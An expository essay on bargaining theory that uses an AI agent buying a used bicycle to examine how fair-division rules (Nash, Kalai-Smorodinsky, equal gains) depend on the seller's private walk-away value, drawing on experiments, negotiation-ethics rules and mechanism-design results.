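# Fair division when the other side's walk-away value is private

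## What does a fair division depend on, and which part of it is hidden?

Bargaining theory studies deals that can benefit both sides on many different terms. If a seller would take as little as $20 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100, both gain at any price in between, but the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) showed that a few general assumptions about rational bargainers are enough to single out one division. Economists have since proposed other solutions, and people use several of these solutions as standards of fairness as well as predictions. Computing any of them requires knowing how each side would fare without a deal, which in ordinary bargaining each side knows only about itself.

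### The bicycle

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to buy a used bicycle. The person the agent negotiates for is its principal, and the seller is the counterpart. AI agents already bargain over second-hand goods. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) mentions FishBargain, which its developers tested with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

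The principal would pay up to $100 for the bicycle. The lowest price the seller would accept is either $20 or $40, and the agent doesn't know which. Each of these figures is a walk-away value, the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would accept. Economists usually call this a "reservation value" or "reservation price".

If the buyer's walk-away value is b, the seller's is s, and the price is p, then the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. Their total gain, called the surplus, is b − s. The price determines how the surplus is divided, but not how large it is. For the bicycle, where b is $100, the surplus is $80 if s is $20 and $60 if s is $40. If s is higher than b, there is no surplus, and the right outcome is no deal.

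An outcome standard is a rule that calls a deal fair or unfair by how it divides the surplus. One could also judge a negotiator by its conduct, such as whether it lied. But an outcome standard appeals to a buyer or seller who worries about facing a very capable machine, because politeness can't make up for a lopsided result. The standard has to measure each side's gains from what that side gets if the two make no deal, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. In the simplest version of the example, the disagreement point is that the principal keeps his money and the seller keeps a bicycle that is worth $20 or $40 to her.

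### Three solutions, one price

Nash's theory presumes that two things matter: how well off the parties are at the status quo, and which combinations of benefits they could reach together (Chen and Maskin, 1999, *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*). Who needs the money, who worked harder and who made the first offer matter only if they change one of these.

Three solutions come up again and again. For a sale at a price they are:

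- Equal gains: choose p so that b − p = p − s.
- Nash: choose p to make the product (b − p)(p − s) as large as possible.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: choose p so that (b − p)/(b − s) = (p − s)/(b − s).

The equal-gains solution comes from *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977). It requires a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's, and in a sale dollars can serve as that scale. Nash's product needs no such scale, because doubling the numbers used to measure one party's gain doubles the product at every price and leaves the best price unchanged. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different axioms and reaches a solution in which each side gets the same fraction of its ideal gain, the most it could get from any deal the other would still accept. The ideal for the agent's principal is to pay exactly s,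 and the ideal for the seller is to receive exactly b. Either ideal would bring a gain of b − s, so both sides of the third line have the same denominator.

When two risk-neutral parties are dividing money, all three solutions give the same price. The first line rearranges to p = (b + s)/2, the midpoint between the walk-away values. The third reduces to the first because the denominators cancel. The second also gives the midpoint, because two gains with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. With s at $20, for example, a price of $60 gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, while a price of $50 gives 50 × 30 = 1,500. The fair price is therefore $60 if the seller's walk-away value is $20, and $70 if it is $40.

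This result is not specific to the three solutions chosen. Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, observe that when both values are known, any symmetric solution leads the two parties to split the gains equally. The philosophical question of which solution is fair can therefore be left open, at least for simple sales. Answering it would not settle the price of the bicycle, because the agent would still not know the other side's walk-away value, which the formula requires.

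The three solutions agree on $60 only when both sides are neutral towards risk. If the seller dislikes risk, so that her satisfaction grows with the square root of her dollar gain, and s is $20, the Nash price falls to about $46.67 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky price to about $50.56, while equal gains in dollars still means $60. The two lower prices fit the usual rule, also reported by Rasmusen, that the more risk-averse party gets less. But the effect can run the other way. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (Van Damme and Lang, 2024) describes two people who bargain over the odds of a lottery for an indivisible dollar, and who get 25 cents each if they cannot agree. Here the standard solutions favour the more risk-averse player, because the certain 25 cents is worth more to someone who dislikes gambling. If one player has the square-root taste and the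 other is neutral, the Nash solution gives the first a 62.5 percent chance of the dollar.

Van Damme and Lang point out that attitudes to risk are also private, so in principle they are a second hidden input. For sums as small as the price of a used bicycle, these attitudes probably matter little, and the midpoint is a reasonable benchmark.

### What a wrong figure does to the price

In p = (b + s)/2, the agent knows b, because its principal supplied it, and will know p once the parties agree on it. Only s is hidden.

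If the agent's estimate of s is off by e dollars, the price it thinks fair is off by e/2. But a fairness standard concerns shares of the surplus, and these can shift by much more than the price does. Suppose the agent believes that the seller's figure is $20 and pays her $60. If the figure is really $40, she gains $20 and the principal gains $40, so she receives one third of the surplus even though the agent was trying to give her half.

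| Seller's true value | Agent's estimate | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $60 | $40 | $40 | 1/2 |
| $40 | $20 | $60 | $20 | $40 | 1/3 |
| $20 | $40 | $70 | $50 | $30 | 5/8 |
| $40 | $40 | $70 | $30 | $30 | 1/2 |

In general, when the agent underestimates the seller's walk-away value s by e dollars, the seller's share of the surplus is 1/2 − e/(2(b − s)). The same error therefore reduces her share more when the surplus, b − s, is smaller. Suppose the principal values the bicycle at $60 instead of $100, while the seller's true figure is still $40 and the agent's estimate is still $20. The agent offers $40, and the seller gains nothing. If the principal values the bicycle at $50, the agent offers $35, and the seller refuses. If the agent treats that offer as final, the principal and seller miss a deal worth $10 to them together.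 An agent that underestimates s by more than the whole surplus always offers less than s, so the seller refuses.

The price, the estimate and the buyer's gain are the same in the first two rows of the table. An observer who had the full transcript and the principal's instructions, but didn't know the seller's true value, therefore could not tell the equal split from the two-to-one split.

Sellers have an obvious reason to leave that value unstated. Under all the standard solutions, if a party's payoff from disagreement rises, the outcome moves in that party's favour, or at least not against it. Theorists call this property disagreement point monotonicity. Van Damme and Lang connect it to the advice in *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury's negotiation manual, that a bargainer should improve her best alternative to a negotiated agreement. For the bicycle, a seller whose figure is $40 gets $10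 more than one whose figure is $20, and a seller who merely persuades the agent that her figure is $40 gets the same extra $10. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling reports an older view that a buyer's bargaining power is the power to mislead the other party about the most the buyer would pay.

### When the seller has another offer

So far the seller's position without a deal has been a single number. Now suppose the bicycle is worth $20 to her if it stays in the shed, and a neighbour has offered her $55 for it. The agent knows both facts. What price is fair?

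One answer is to treat the neighbour's offer as what happens without a deal. Her disagreement payoff is then $55, and the midpoint between $55 and $100 is $77.50. Economists have often used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula in this way. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) calls the practice naive.

The other answer comes from asking how the haggling would go. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied bargaining by alternating offers. One side proposes a price, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer. They have a reason to agree because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. If they are impatient, each round of delay shrinks a gain to a fraction d of its size. A rational proposer offers the other side what it would be worth to that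 side now to refuse and become the proposer one round later. If a proposer's share of the surplus is x, the responder therefore gets dx, and x + dx = 1, so x = 1/(1 + d). If d is 0.9 and the surplus is $80, the side that opens gets about $42.11 and the other about $37.89. The price is then about $57.89 if the agent opens and $62.11 if the seller does. As the delay between offers shrinks, d approaches 1 and both prices approach $60, the Nash solution measured from the $20.

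If the seller can now leave and sell to the neighbour after any refusal, she can get $55, a gain of $35 over keeping the bicycle. Staying gains her at least $37.89, so leaving would make her worse off, and an agent that understands this has no reason to raise its offer when she threatens to leave. The price stays near $60. If the neighbour had offered $65, the threat would be credible, and the agent would have to pay $65, but no more. Economists call this the outside option principle: another offer sets a minimum on what a party receives, and it has no effect if the party would receive more anyway.

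So the two readings differ by $17.50 on a bicycle, even though both sides know every fact. They also disagree about whether $60 is a fair price. The seller has an offer of $55 and would not sell for less, so her walk-away value is now $55 and the surplus measured from it is $45. At $60 she gets $5 of that, or one ninth. Measured from the $20 that the bicycle is worth to her during an impasse, the same price gives her $40, half of the $80 surplus. If the equal-gains split means equal gains over walk-away values, the fair price is $77.50, and the outside option principle predicts that two rational bargainers would not agree on it.

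Which reading fits depends on how the talks can end. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways to fail: a party leaves for its best alternative, an outside event breaks off the talks, or the two sides refuse each other's offers forever. In their analysis, each party's gain is measured against what it would get in the endless impasse if impatience drives the parties to agree, and against what it would get after a breakdown if the risk of an interruption does. The option to leave matters only if it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, add the case in which both sides make one final demand and the talks cannot resume if the demands clash. In that case the seller does fall back on the neighbour's $55, and $77.50 is the correct application of Nash's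 formula.

The results of the experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton fit the outside option principle better than the naive method. That is decent evidence about how people settle, but the theory behind the principle is sensitive to the details of the model. Binmore and colleagues report in their 1989 survey that if a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer, instead of after refusing an offer itself, several outcomes become possible, and the other side believes the threat to leave in only some of them. Shaked, who invented this model, had in mind markets where people close binding deals quickly by telephone. An agent that buys a bicycle through a messaging app is arguably closer to that than to a bazaar. Binmore and colleagues also call it worrying that Harsanyi and Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

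There is a deeper reason not to treat $60 as the fair price. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein aim to predict what rational bargainers will agree on, and they say their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. Someone who cares about justice could reply that the seller gives up the neighbour's $55, so a deal at $60 leaves her only $5 better off while the principal gains $40. Someone else could answer that she was never going to take the $55 while she could get a better price. Anyone applying an outcome standard has to choose between these replies first, and knowing more about the seller would not settle the choice.

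### A number the seller may not have

Even a candid seller may have no exact figure to give. Nash assumed that each bargainer "can accurately compare his desires for various things", and the usual models make the same assumption. A person clearing out a shed may know only that she would refuse $10 and gladly accept $50. If she can honestly say only that her walk-away value is between $20 and $40, then the midpoint is between $60 and $70, and every price in that range is equally defensible as the fair one.

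Her figure may also depend on a forecast. Suppose the neighbour hasn't firmly committed, and she thinks there is an even chance he will turn up with his $55. If he doesn't, she keeps a bicycle worth $20 to her. Turning the agent down is then worth $37.50 to her on average, and less on a day when she is more pessimistic about the neighbour. She could give two honest answers a week apart that differ by enough to change which split counts as equal.

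The agent can also influence the figure. Bergemann and colleagues cite psychological research in which an opening offer shifted the other side's reference point and predicted the final price. This doesn't show that a low first offer changes the least a seller would take, because a reference point is different from a walk-away value. But if she is unsure of that minimum, an opening bid of $25 could plausibly lower it, and an agent that then paid the midpoint would be splitting equally from a baseline it had helped to lower. The principal's $100 may be just as uncertain. An error in either b or s moves the midpoint by half the size of the error, though the agent can ask its principal about b again.

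The agent can deal with the seller's walk-away value in three ways. It can ask her, but under a midpoint rule she gains fifty cents for every dollar she adds to her answer, if the agent believes it. It can estimate the value from what she says and does and from whatever else it can find out about her. Or it can use a public reference price instead, such as the going rate for bicycles of that make and age.

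## Why not simply ask the other side for its walk-away value?

Suppose the principal would pay up to $100, and the agent announces that it will split the gain equally and asks the seller for the least she would take. If her true minimum is $20 but she says $40, the agent pays her $70 instead of $60. If she says $80, it pays her $90, so she gains $70 and the principal gains only $10.

Only the risk of losing the deal limits how much the seller exaggerates her walk-away value. She doesn't know the buyer's limit. If her true value were $20 and the buyer's limit were $60, claiming $80 would end the talks and waste a surplus of $40. Exaggerating can get her a better price but lowers her chance of selling, so how far she should go depends on what she believes about the buyer's limit.

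The agent has the same temptation, because the midpoint also depends on the principal's figure, which the seller can't check. If the agent claims a limit of $80 and the seller honestly says $20, the price drops to $50. If both sides shade their figures by $20, the price returns to $60, but the lies cancel out only because they are the same size. If they add up to more than the surplus, no deal appears possible.

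### Misreporting to a bargaining solution

In an early paper, *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) considered two people who divide a single good by Nash's solution after each reports his attitude to risk. Because the more risk-averse person gets less, each does best to claim that he doesn't mind risk at all, whatever the other claims. Both therefore make this claim, and each gets half.

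This works out well because nobody in the model can claim to enjoy risk, so both parties exaggerate up to the same limit. A claim about a walk-away value has no such limit. Suppose both parties know that the buyer's true value is $100 and the seller's is $20, but the price must still be the midpoint of whatever they report. If the seller insists on $90, the buyer's best reply is to report $90 too, because anything lower loses the deal. If the buyer insists on $30, the seller's best reply is $30. Any price from $20 to $100 can come about in this way. In each case the two reports match, so the reported gain is zero and the rule counts the price as an equal split.

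Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied a richer case, in which two people divide several goods and each reports a full numerical description of their tastes. One outcome of the resulting game is the division they would reach if they started with equal budgets and traded at market prices according to their true tastes. That division is reasonable, but Sobel's result covers a class of solutions that includes both Nash's and that of Kalai and Smorodinsky. Even if one of these solutions seems fairer, both could therefore produce the same allocation once the parties choose what to report.

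### A game of sealed offers

The bicycle case is harder than these because neither side knows the other's true value. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses this situation when the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. They trade if the buyer offers at least what the seller asks. In the version relevant here, the midpoint rule is applied to the offers they report, so the price is halfway between the two.

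Write v for the buyer's walk-away value and c for the seller's, as the literature on this game does. Suppose each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for $100, and that each side knows its own value but only the range of the other's. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other. In the best-known equilibrium both strategies are straight lines:

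- The buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12.
- The seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

To see why the buyer can't improve on his line, suppose the seller follows hers. Her asks then range evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises his offer x by a tiny amount, he gains deals with sellers who ask almost exactly x, and each is worth v − x to him. But he also pays half of the increase on every deal he would have made anyway, which means deals with sellers who ask between 1/4 and x. He should stop where the two effects balance, at v − x = (x − 1/4)/2, and solving for x gives 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller faces offers that range evenly from 1/12 to 3/4. For her ask y the same reasoning gives y − c = (3/4 − y)/2, and so y = 2c/3 + 1/4. (A buyer with a value below 1/4 offers more than the bicycle is worth to him on this formula, but it does him no harm, since no seller asks that little.)

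The offer reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Deals with a smaller surplus fail, even though both sides would have gained from them. If t is the difference v − c, its probability density for positive values is 1 − t, so the average surplus available per pair is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only the deals that go through, the integral runs from 1/4 to 1 and equals 9/64. The parties therefore realise about 84 percent of the possible gain. They miss 7 in 16 of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable ones. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, note that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rule gives a higher average gain in equilibrium with values like these.

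The deals that do go through are usually unequal. Three examples, with the seller always at 0.3:

| Buyer's value | Offer | Ask | Price | True midpoint | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.683 | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 0.7 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.450 | no deal | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the price would split the surplus equally if the two sealed figures were true. Measured by the true values, the buyer gets five ninths of the surplus, because he understates his value by about 0.217 while the seller overstates hers by 0.150. In general the price is (v + c)/3 + 1/6, which equals the true midpoint only when v + c = 1. In the last row, the buyer and seller miss a deal worth 0.2.

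If the seller follows the line, her ask reveals her true value. An ask of 0.45, for example, can only come from a seller at 0.3. But the agent can't rely on working backwards to her true value and paying the real midpoint, because the line is a best reply to a particular pricing rule. If she knew that the agent would subtract her exaggeration before setting the price, she would exaggerate more.

The line is also not the only way to play. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites a proof by Satterthwaite and Williams that the game's equilibria form a continuous two-parameter family. In one, every seller asks 1 and every buyer offers 0, so nobody trades and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. In others, both sides trade only at a single fixed price. If that price is 1/2 and they trade whenever it suits both, they realise 75 percent of the gain. So even an agent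 that understood the theory perfectly would need to know which equilibrium the seller had in mind.

### What people do with the sealed offers

Radner and Schotter (1989) ran eight experiments on this game for *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*. Their subjects captured a large part of the gains, and the subjects' offers broadly resembled the straight-line strategies. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) found good agreement with the same equilibrium in two further experiments, in which each subject bargained for 50 rounds.

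Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, report that bargainers rarely offer their true values. In their baseline, drawn from earlier experiments, buyers' values ranged from 0 to 200 and sellers' from 0 to 100. Buyers offered their exact value 9.7 percent of the time, and sellers 2.5 percent. More than two thirds of the buyers' offers and four fifths of the sellers' were off by more than five units. The pairs still realised 86.2 percent of the possible gain, close to the roughly 89 percent that the linear equilibrium would yield with these ranges.

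Some people misstate their walk-away values even when they can't gain by it. Parco and Murphy tested 40 undergraduates, using a bonus from the experimenter that made honesty the best policy. With the bonus, a player's own offer affected whether a deal happened but not what he earned from it, and the instructions made this explicit. Honest offers rose to 30.9 percent among buyers and 22.2 percent among sellers, but more than 40 percent of offers on each side were still off by more than five units. Some of the misstatement therefore looks like habit or distrust of the instructions, so an agent that truthfully told a seller "you can't gain by exaggerating" might still not get an honest number.

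Bargainers do not necessarily calculate the equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, the earlier version of their paper, point out that a mixture of fairly shallow reasoners produces the same straight line on average. A quarter of them would respond as if facing an opponent who picks numbers at random, and the rest would respond as if facing someone from that quarter.

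Their own experiment separates the two explanations better. In its main version, the seller's value was 10 or 70 and the buyer's was 30 or 90, each with equal probability, and the midpoint rule applied as before. These values allow an equilibrium in which every worthwhile deal goes through, but the 272 students, who each played 40 rounds, didn't find it. When they faced only each other, a buyer at 90 traded with a seller at 10 85 percent of the time, but with a seller at 70 only 55 percent of the time. A buyer at 30 and a seller at 10 traded 44 percent of the time. Bergemann and colleagues found that even the strongest language-model negotiators also missed some gains when values were private.

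Sellers with a value of 10 and buyers with a value of 90 had a lot to hide, and they revealed their value only 7 percent of the time. Sellers at 70 revealed theirs 34 percent of the time and buyers at 30 did so 25 percent of the time, even though they had little to gain from lying. The experimenters asked players to report their value in some sessions and to make a bid in others. Asking for a value made players with little to hide more honest and had no effect on the others.

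In half of the sessions, each player had a one-in-four chance of meeting a computer that always submitted its true value. Players did not shade their reported values more to exploit it, though theory gives some reason to fear they would. Expected gains were, if anything, higher, because the computer closed more deals. This is mildly encouraging for a candid agent, but it doesn't show that candour was good for whoever was in the computer's position, since the players were already shading heavily.

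### Asking face to face

People who talk before making sealed offers do better than those who don't, and sometimes better than equilibrium theory allows. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found this especially when people talked in person, and traced it to pairs who settled on a single price that reflected both values. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared talk in person, written messages and no communication to study how bargainers come to disclose their values.

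Possajennikov and Saran added two sessions of this kind, in which 32 students talked for three minutes before submitting their offers. The pairs realised 88 percent of the surplus, compared with about 75 percent in the later rounds of the same game without talk. Of the students with little to hide, 94 percent told the truth about their value. Of those with a lot to hide, 56 percent told the truth and 36 percent lied by claiming the less favourable position. When the stated values left room for a deal, the pair usually agreed on one price, which was in the middle 96 percent of the time.

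These students did roughly what the agent in the bicycle example proposes: they asked, believed the answer, and split the stated gain equally. This method lets a liar gain at an honest person's expense. In 48 of the recorded conversations, the buyer's walk-away value was 90 and the seller's was 10, so a price of 50 would have given each a gain of 40. Both told the truth in only 10 of these. In 19 others, the seller admitted to 10 while the buyer claimed 30, and all 19 pairs traded. At the midpoint of those stated values, 20, the honest seller gains 10 and the lying buyer gains 70. In another seven conversations, the seller lied to an honest buyer, and those pairs all traded too.

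Lying did lose some trades. When buyers at 90 claimed to be at 30 and the seller was really at 70, only four of seven pairs traded. But that risk is too small to deter a buyer who works out the average gain. If the seller is honest and equally likely to be at 10 or 70, an honest buyer at 90 gains 40 or 10, an average of 25. A liar gains 70 half of the time, an average of 35, even if every seller at 70 walks away. The evidence comes from small numbers of students playing for modest sums, and more than half of those with something to hide were honest anyway, which deserves some weight. People who bargain through software and never see each other may find it easier to lie.

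The bicycle example shows who bears the loss. Two sellers would both accept $20. The first says $20 and gets $60, while the second says $40 and gets $70. The agent applied the same rule to both and could truthfully tell each of them that it split the reported gain equally, but the principal loses $10 because the second seller lied. If the agent learns from experience that sellers add about $20, and starts subtracting $20 from whatever they say, the second seller gets $60. The first gets only $50, because the agent treats her honest $20 as zero. The correction makes up the principal's losses on average, but it takes $10 from the seller who told the truth.

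Something similar happens in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Against buyers who follow the linear strategy, a seller whose walk-away value is 0.3 earns about 0.076 on average by asking for 0.3, and about 0.101 by asking for 0.45. The honest seller sells more often but earns only three quarters as much.

### Is the lie even against the rules?

American lawyers have a rule about this kind of statement, though no professional code binds a person selling a bicycle. Rule 4.1(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules prohibits a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*, most of the state rules that directly govern lawyers are based on the Model Rules. Comment 2 to Rule 4.1 excludes estimates of price or value and a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement because, by the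 conventions of negotiation, people ordinarily don't take them as statements of material fact.

In an example from the law firm Stinson, a client has authorised its lawyer to pay up to $15 a share, and the lawyer says that $12 is "all I will offer". On Stinson's reading of the comment, everyone in a negotiation expects nobody to rely on such a statement. Todd writes in a District of Columbia Bar column that the rule "permits a degree of guile". The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) explains that the equivalent comment in Texas treats these statements as negotiating positions.

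The tolerance does not extend to facts beyond the party's own state of mind. Formal Opinion 06-439, from the bar association's ethics committee, gives the costs of an alternative settlement and the availability of a witness as examples of statements of fact, according to the State Bar of Arizona. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) describes a lawyer who misstates a cost that will really be only $20 per employee. The rule forbids this because it is a false statement of material fact. A lie about how much insurance coverage is available also counts as one, according to *Office of the General Counsel*.

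Not everyone accepts even this much deception. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* argues that the word "ordinarily" in the comment allows for exceptions, so lying about a client's limit can sometimes break the rule. The version published by North Dakota Courts (2006) forbids any statement of fact or law that the lawyer knows to be false, material or not, and its comment contains no exemption for negotiation. It can also matter who hears the lie. In an example from *Negotiations Involving Tribunals and Lawyers' Associated Duty of Candor*, a lawyer gives a false "top dollar" of $750,000 to a magistrate who is pressing for a settlement, and that counts as a lie about a fact.

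The usual defence of the exemption is that nobody is deceived, since experienced negotiators discount what they hear. This is fairly plausible for lawyers who deal with other lawyers. But if both sides follow this convention, the seller's stated figure is too unreliable to use for dividing a surplus fairly. A side that has never heard of the convention will answer honestly and lose, and a person who sells one bicycle every ten years is less likely than a lawyer to know about it.

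### Proof, and what silence reveals

Following the legal line, the agent could partly solve the problem by ignoring the seller's claims about what she would accept and giving weight only to what she can prove. For example, the agent can check a neighbour's written offer of $50, perhaps by writing to the neighbour. This assumes that another offer should count as the disagreement point, despite the earlier doubt about that.

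The agent can't force the seller to show anything, so it has to decide what to infer when she shows nothing. Suppose every seller has a written offer of $20, $30, $40, $50 or $60, all equally common, and that this offer is her walk-away value. If she shows her offer, the agent pays the midpoint between $100 and that offer. Otherwise it pays the midpoint between $100 and the average offer among sellers who stay silent. If nobody shows an offer, that average is $40 and everyone gets $70. But a seller with $60 would get $80 by showing her offer, and a seller with $50 would get $75. Once these two show their offers, the average among the silent sellers falls to $30 and their price to $65. The seller with $40 then shows her offer to get $70, which lowers the average to $25, and the seller with $30 does the same. Only the seller with $20 has no reason to show her offer, so the agent can infer from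 her silence that she has $20.

Economists call this unravelling. When it works, the agent divides every deal equally without having to trust anyone. But it assumes that every seller could prove her value if she wanted to, and many can't. The neighbour may have made his offer in conversation, or the seller may want $60 because she is fond of the bicycle, and no document can show either.

Suppose that half of the sellers, at every value, have no proof. Sellers with offers of $20 or $30 can then stay silent and pass for sellers who have nothing to show. The average value among the silent settles at about $35.71, and the agent pays them about $67.86. A seller who hides an offer of $20 gains $47.86 of an $80 surplus, while a seller who really needs $60 but can't prove it gains $7.86 of a $40 surplus, about a fifth. The scheme removes the reward for lying but penalizes sellers who lack documents,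 and there is no reason to think those sellers have been less honest.

Even good proof only partly establishes the seller's walk-away value. A written offer of $50 shows that she can get $50 elsewhere, so her walk-away value is at least $50, but she might refuse to sell for less than $65. No document shows that she has no other offer. A friend can also easily write a sham offer of $80, so how much an offer proves depends on how well the agent can check that the friend would really pay.

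How much an agent should infer from silence also depends on why people stay silent. The simple model includes only strategic reasons, but a seller may consider her finances private or may not have worked out a figure. In seven of the students' conversations, neither side named a value. All seven pairs could gain from a deal, and all seven traded.

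## Can any rule reward honesty and still split the gain equally?

If the seller cannot prove her walk-away value, the agent can still try to give her a reason to report it honestly. Before she names a figure, it could announce a rule for how its price, and perhaps its probability of buying, will depend on that figure. The rule is truthful if no party does better by misreporting its value, and efficient if every deal that creates a surplus takes place. The agent wants a truthful, efficient rule that pays $60 to a seller who would accept as little as $20 and $70 to one who would accept as little as $40.

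A truthful rule can achieve anything that a more elaborate procedure can, even one with several rounds of offers or a mediator. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains this result, which economists call the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask each side in confidence for its value, work out what someone with that value would have done in the game, and carry out the result. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had the false value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

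In the sealed-offer game, the mediator would shade both figures exactly as the parties would have done, so they have no reason to shade their own. The reports are then honest, but the splits are as unequal as before and the same deals fail.

### When both sides know that a deal is worth making

The bicycle looks like an easy case because the principal would pay $100 and the seller would accept $20 or $40, so both sides know that some deal beats no deal. Van Damme and Lang study the general case, in which both parties know what every possible agreement would be worth to each of them, and the only private information is what each would get without an agreement.

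Under a truthful and efficient rule, a party's expected payoff cannot depend on its private alternative. The proof assumes a linear frontier, which means that among the best available agreements, each unit one side gains reduces the other side's payoff by a fixed amount. This holds when risk-neutral parties negotiate a price. The proof also assumes full support, which means that every combination of the two sides' private values has some chance of occurring.

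"Payoff" here means what a party ends up with, before subtracting what it gave up. The seller's payoff is the price if she sells, or what the bicycle is worth to her if she keeps it. So if the agent always buys, the theorem implies that both sellers expect the same price.

This is easy to prove when the two sides' walk-away values are independent, meaning that neither is evidence about the other. Every report leads to a sale, so a seller with a walk-away value of $20 and one with a value of $40 both care only about the price, and any given report brings them the same expected price. If one report brought a higher expected price than the others, both sellers would make it, so a truthful rule has to offer the same expected price for every report.

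Suppose a seller with a good alternative usually meets a buyer with a poor one. When she claims to have another offer, the buyer's own situation is evidence that she is telling the truth, and the seller knows this. Van Damme and Lang prove that even with this correlation, a rule cannot be both efficient and responsive to such claims, though they say they expected that it could be.

Their proof treats the rule as a game in which each side's move is its report. Because the rule is efficient, the parties divide the same total whatever they report, so one side can gain only what the other loses. For a bicycle worth $100 to the buyer, that total is $100. In such a game, each side can guarantee itself a certain average payoff by choosing its report at random with the right odds. The two guaranteed amounts add up to the total, for example $65 for the seller and $35 for the buyer.

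An honest seller must then expect at least $65, whatever her walk-away value, because otherwise she would switch to the random report. If sellers with some walk-away value, such as $40, expected more than $65, sellers would average more than $65 and buyers less than $35. But buyers can guarantee themselves $35, so some of them would stop reporting honestly. Every seller therefore expects exactly $65.

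The same reasoning changes the outcome of the lottery for an indivisible dollar. Nash's solution favoured the more risk-averse player when both players knew each other's tastes. If those tastes are private, and both players are certain to prefer a coin flip to disagreement, the coin flip is the only symmetric outcome that a truthful and efficient rule allows.

Van Damme and Lang conclude that the advice in *Getting to Yes* to improve one's alternative is incomplete. If nobody can verify the seller's new offer and the parties always reach a deal, the offer may not affect the price at all. But the theorem also protects sellers from an agent that could dictate the rule. The agent would like to pay each seller exactly her walk-away value, but to buy from both it must pay each at least $40, so the seller whose walk-away value is $20 gains at least $20.

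### Where the theorem stops

The proof relies on the parties dividing the full total after every pair of reports. If some pairs of reports can't both be true, the agent and the seller could agree to cancel the deal when such a pair turns up. For example, if exactly one side has a strong alternative in every case, they could give more to the side that claims one, and cancel if both sides do or neither does. Honest parties would never have to cancel, and a liar would always lose the deal. This case is nearly the same as having no private information, since each side can work out the other's position from its own.

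There are also exceptions with three or more parties. Van Damme and Lang describe three players who compete for a prize and each report one of two types, which are possible values of a player's private alternative. If all three reports match, each player gets an equal chance at the prize, and if only two match, those two share it. When types usually coincide, a liar's report usually matches no one else's, so the liar gets nothing. The rule always awards the prize, and players of different types can expect different amounts. This no longer works if the types are independent, however many players there are.

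A further exception is possible when the frontier isn't a straight line, but only if both players have at least three types. In van Damme and Lang's example, winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each player, which is better than a coin flip. Players are either weak or one of two kinds of strong, and strong players almost always meet weak ones. A strong player expects about 0.75 and a weak one about 0.58. A weak player who claims to be strong almost certainly faces a strong counterpart. The rule then gives everything to one of them, so the liar can expect only about 0.5.

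The threat works because a gamble between winning and losing is worth less to the two players together than the compromise. The gamble still counts as efficient, because nobody can gain from changing its result without someone else losing. Two risk-neutral parties dividing a sum of money can't make this threat, because every division adds up to the same total, so the exception is of little use for buying a bicycle.

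In the published version of their paper, van Damme and Lang also set a condition on budgets when money changes hands. Without it, a rule could include a rare threat that the seller keeps the bicycle and takes all of the buyer's money. That outcome is technically efficient, since no change could help the buyer without hurting the seller. The condition ensures that the buyer has enough money to refuse to take part in such a rule. If the seller has no cash and her two possible values are equally likely, their formula requires the buyer to have more than $200. An agent that pays only when it receives the bicycle avoids the problem without meeting this condition.

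### Equal gains for everyone

If the agent pays every seller $65, a seller with a walk-away value of $20 gains $45 and one with a walk-away value of $40 gains $25. The buyer gains $35 in both cases. The theorem requires the payment to be the same for both sellers, so their gains must differ by $20.

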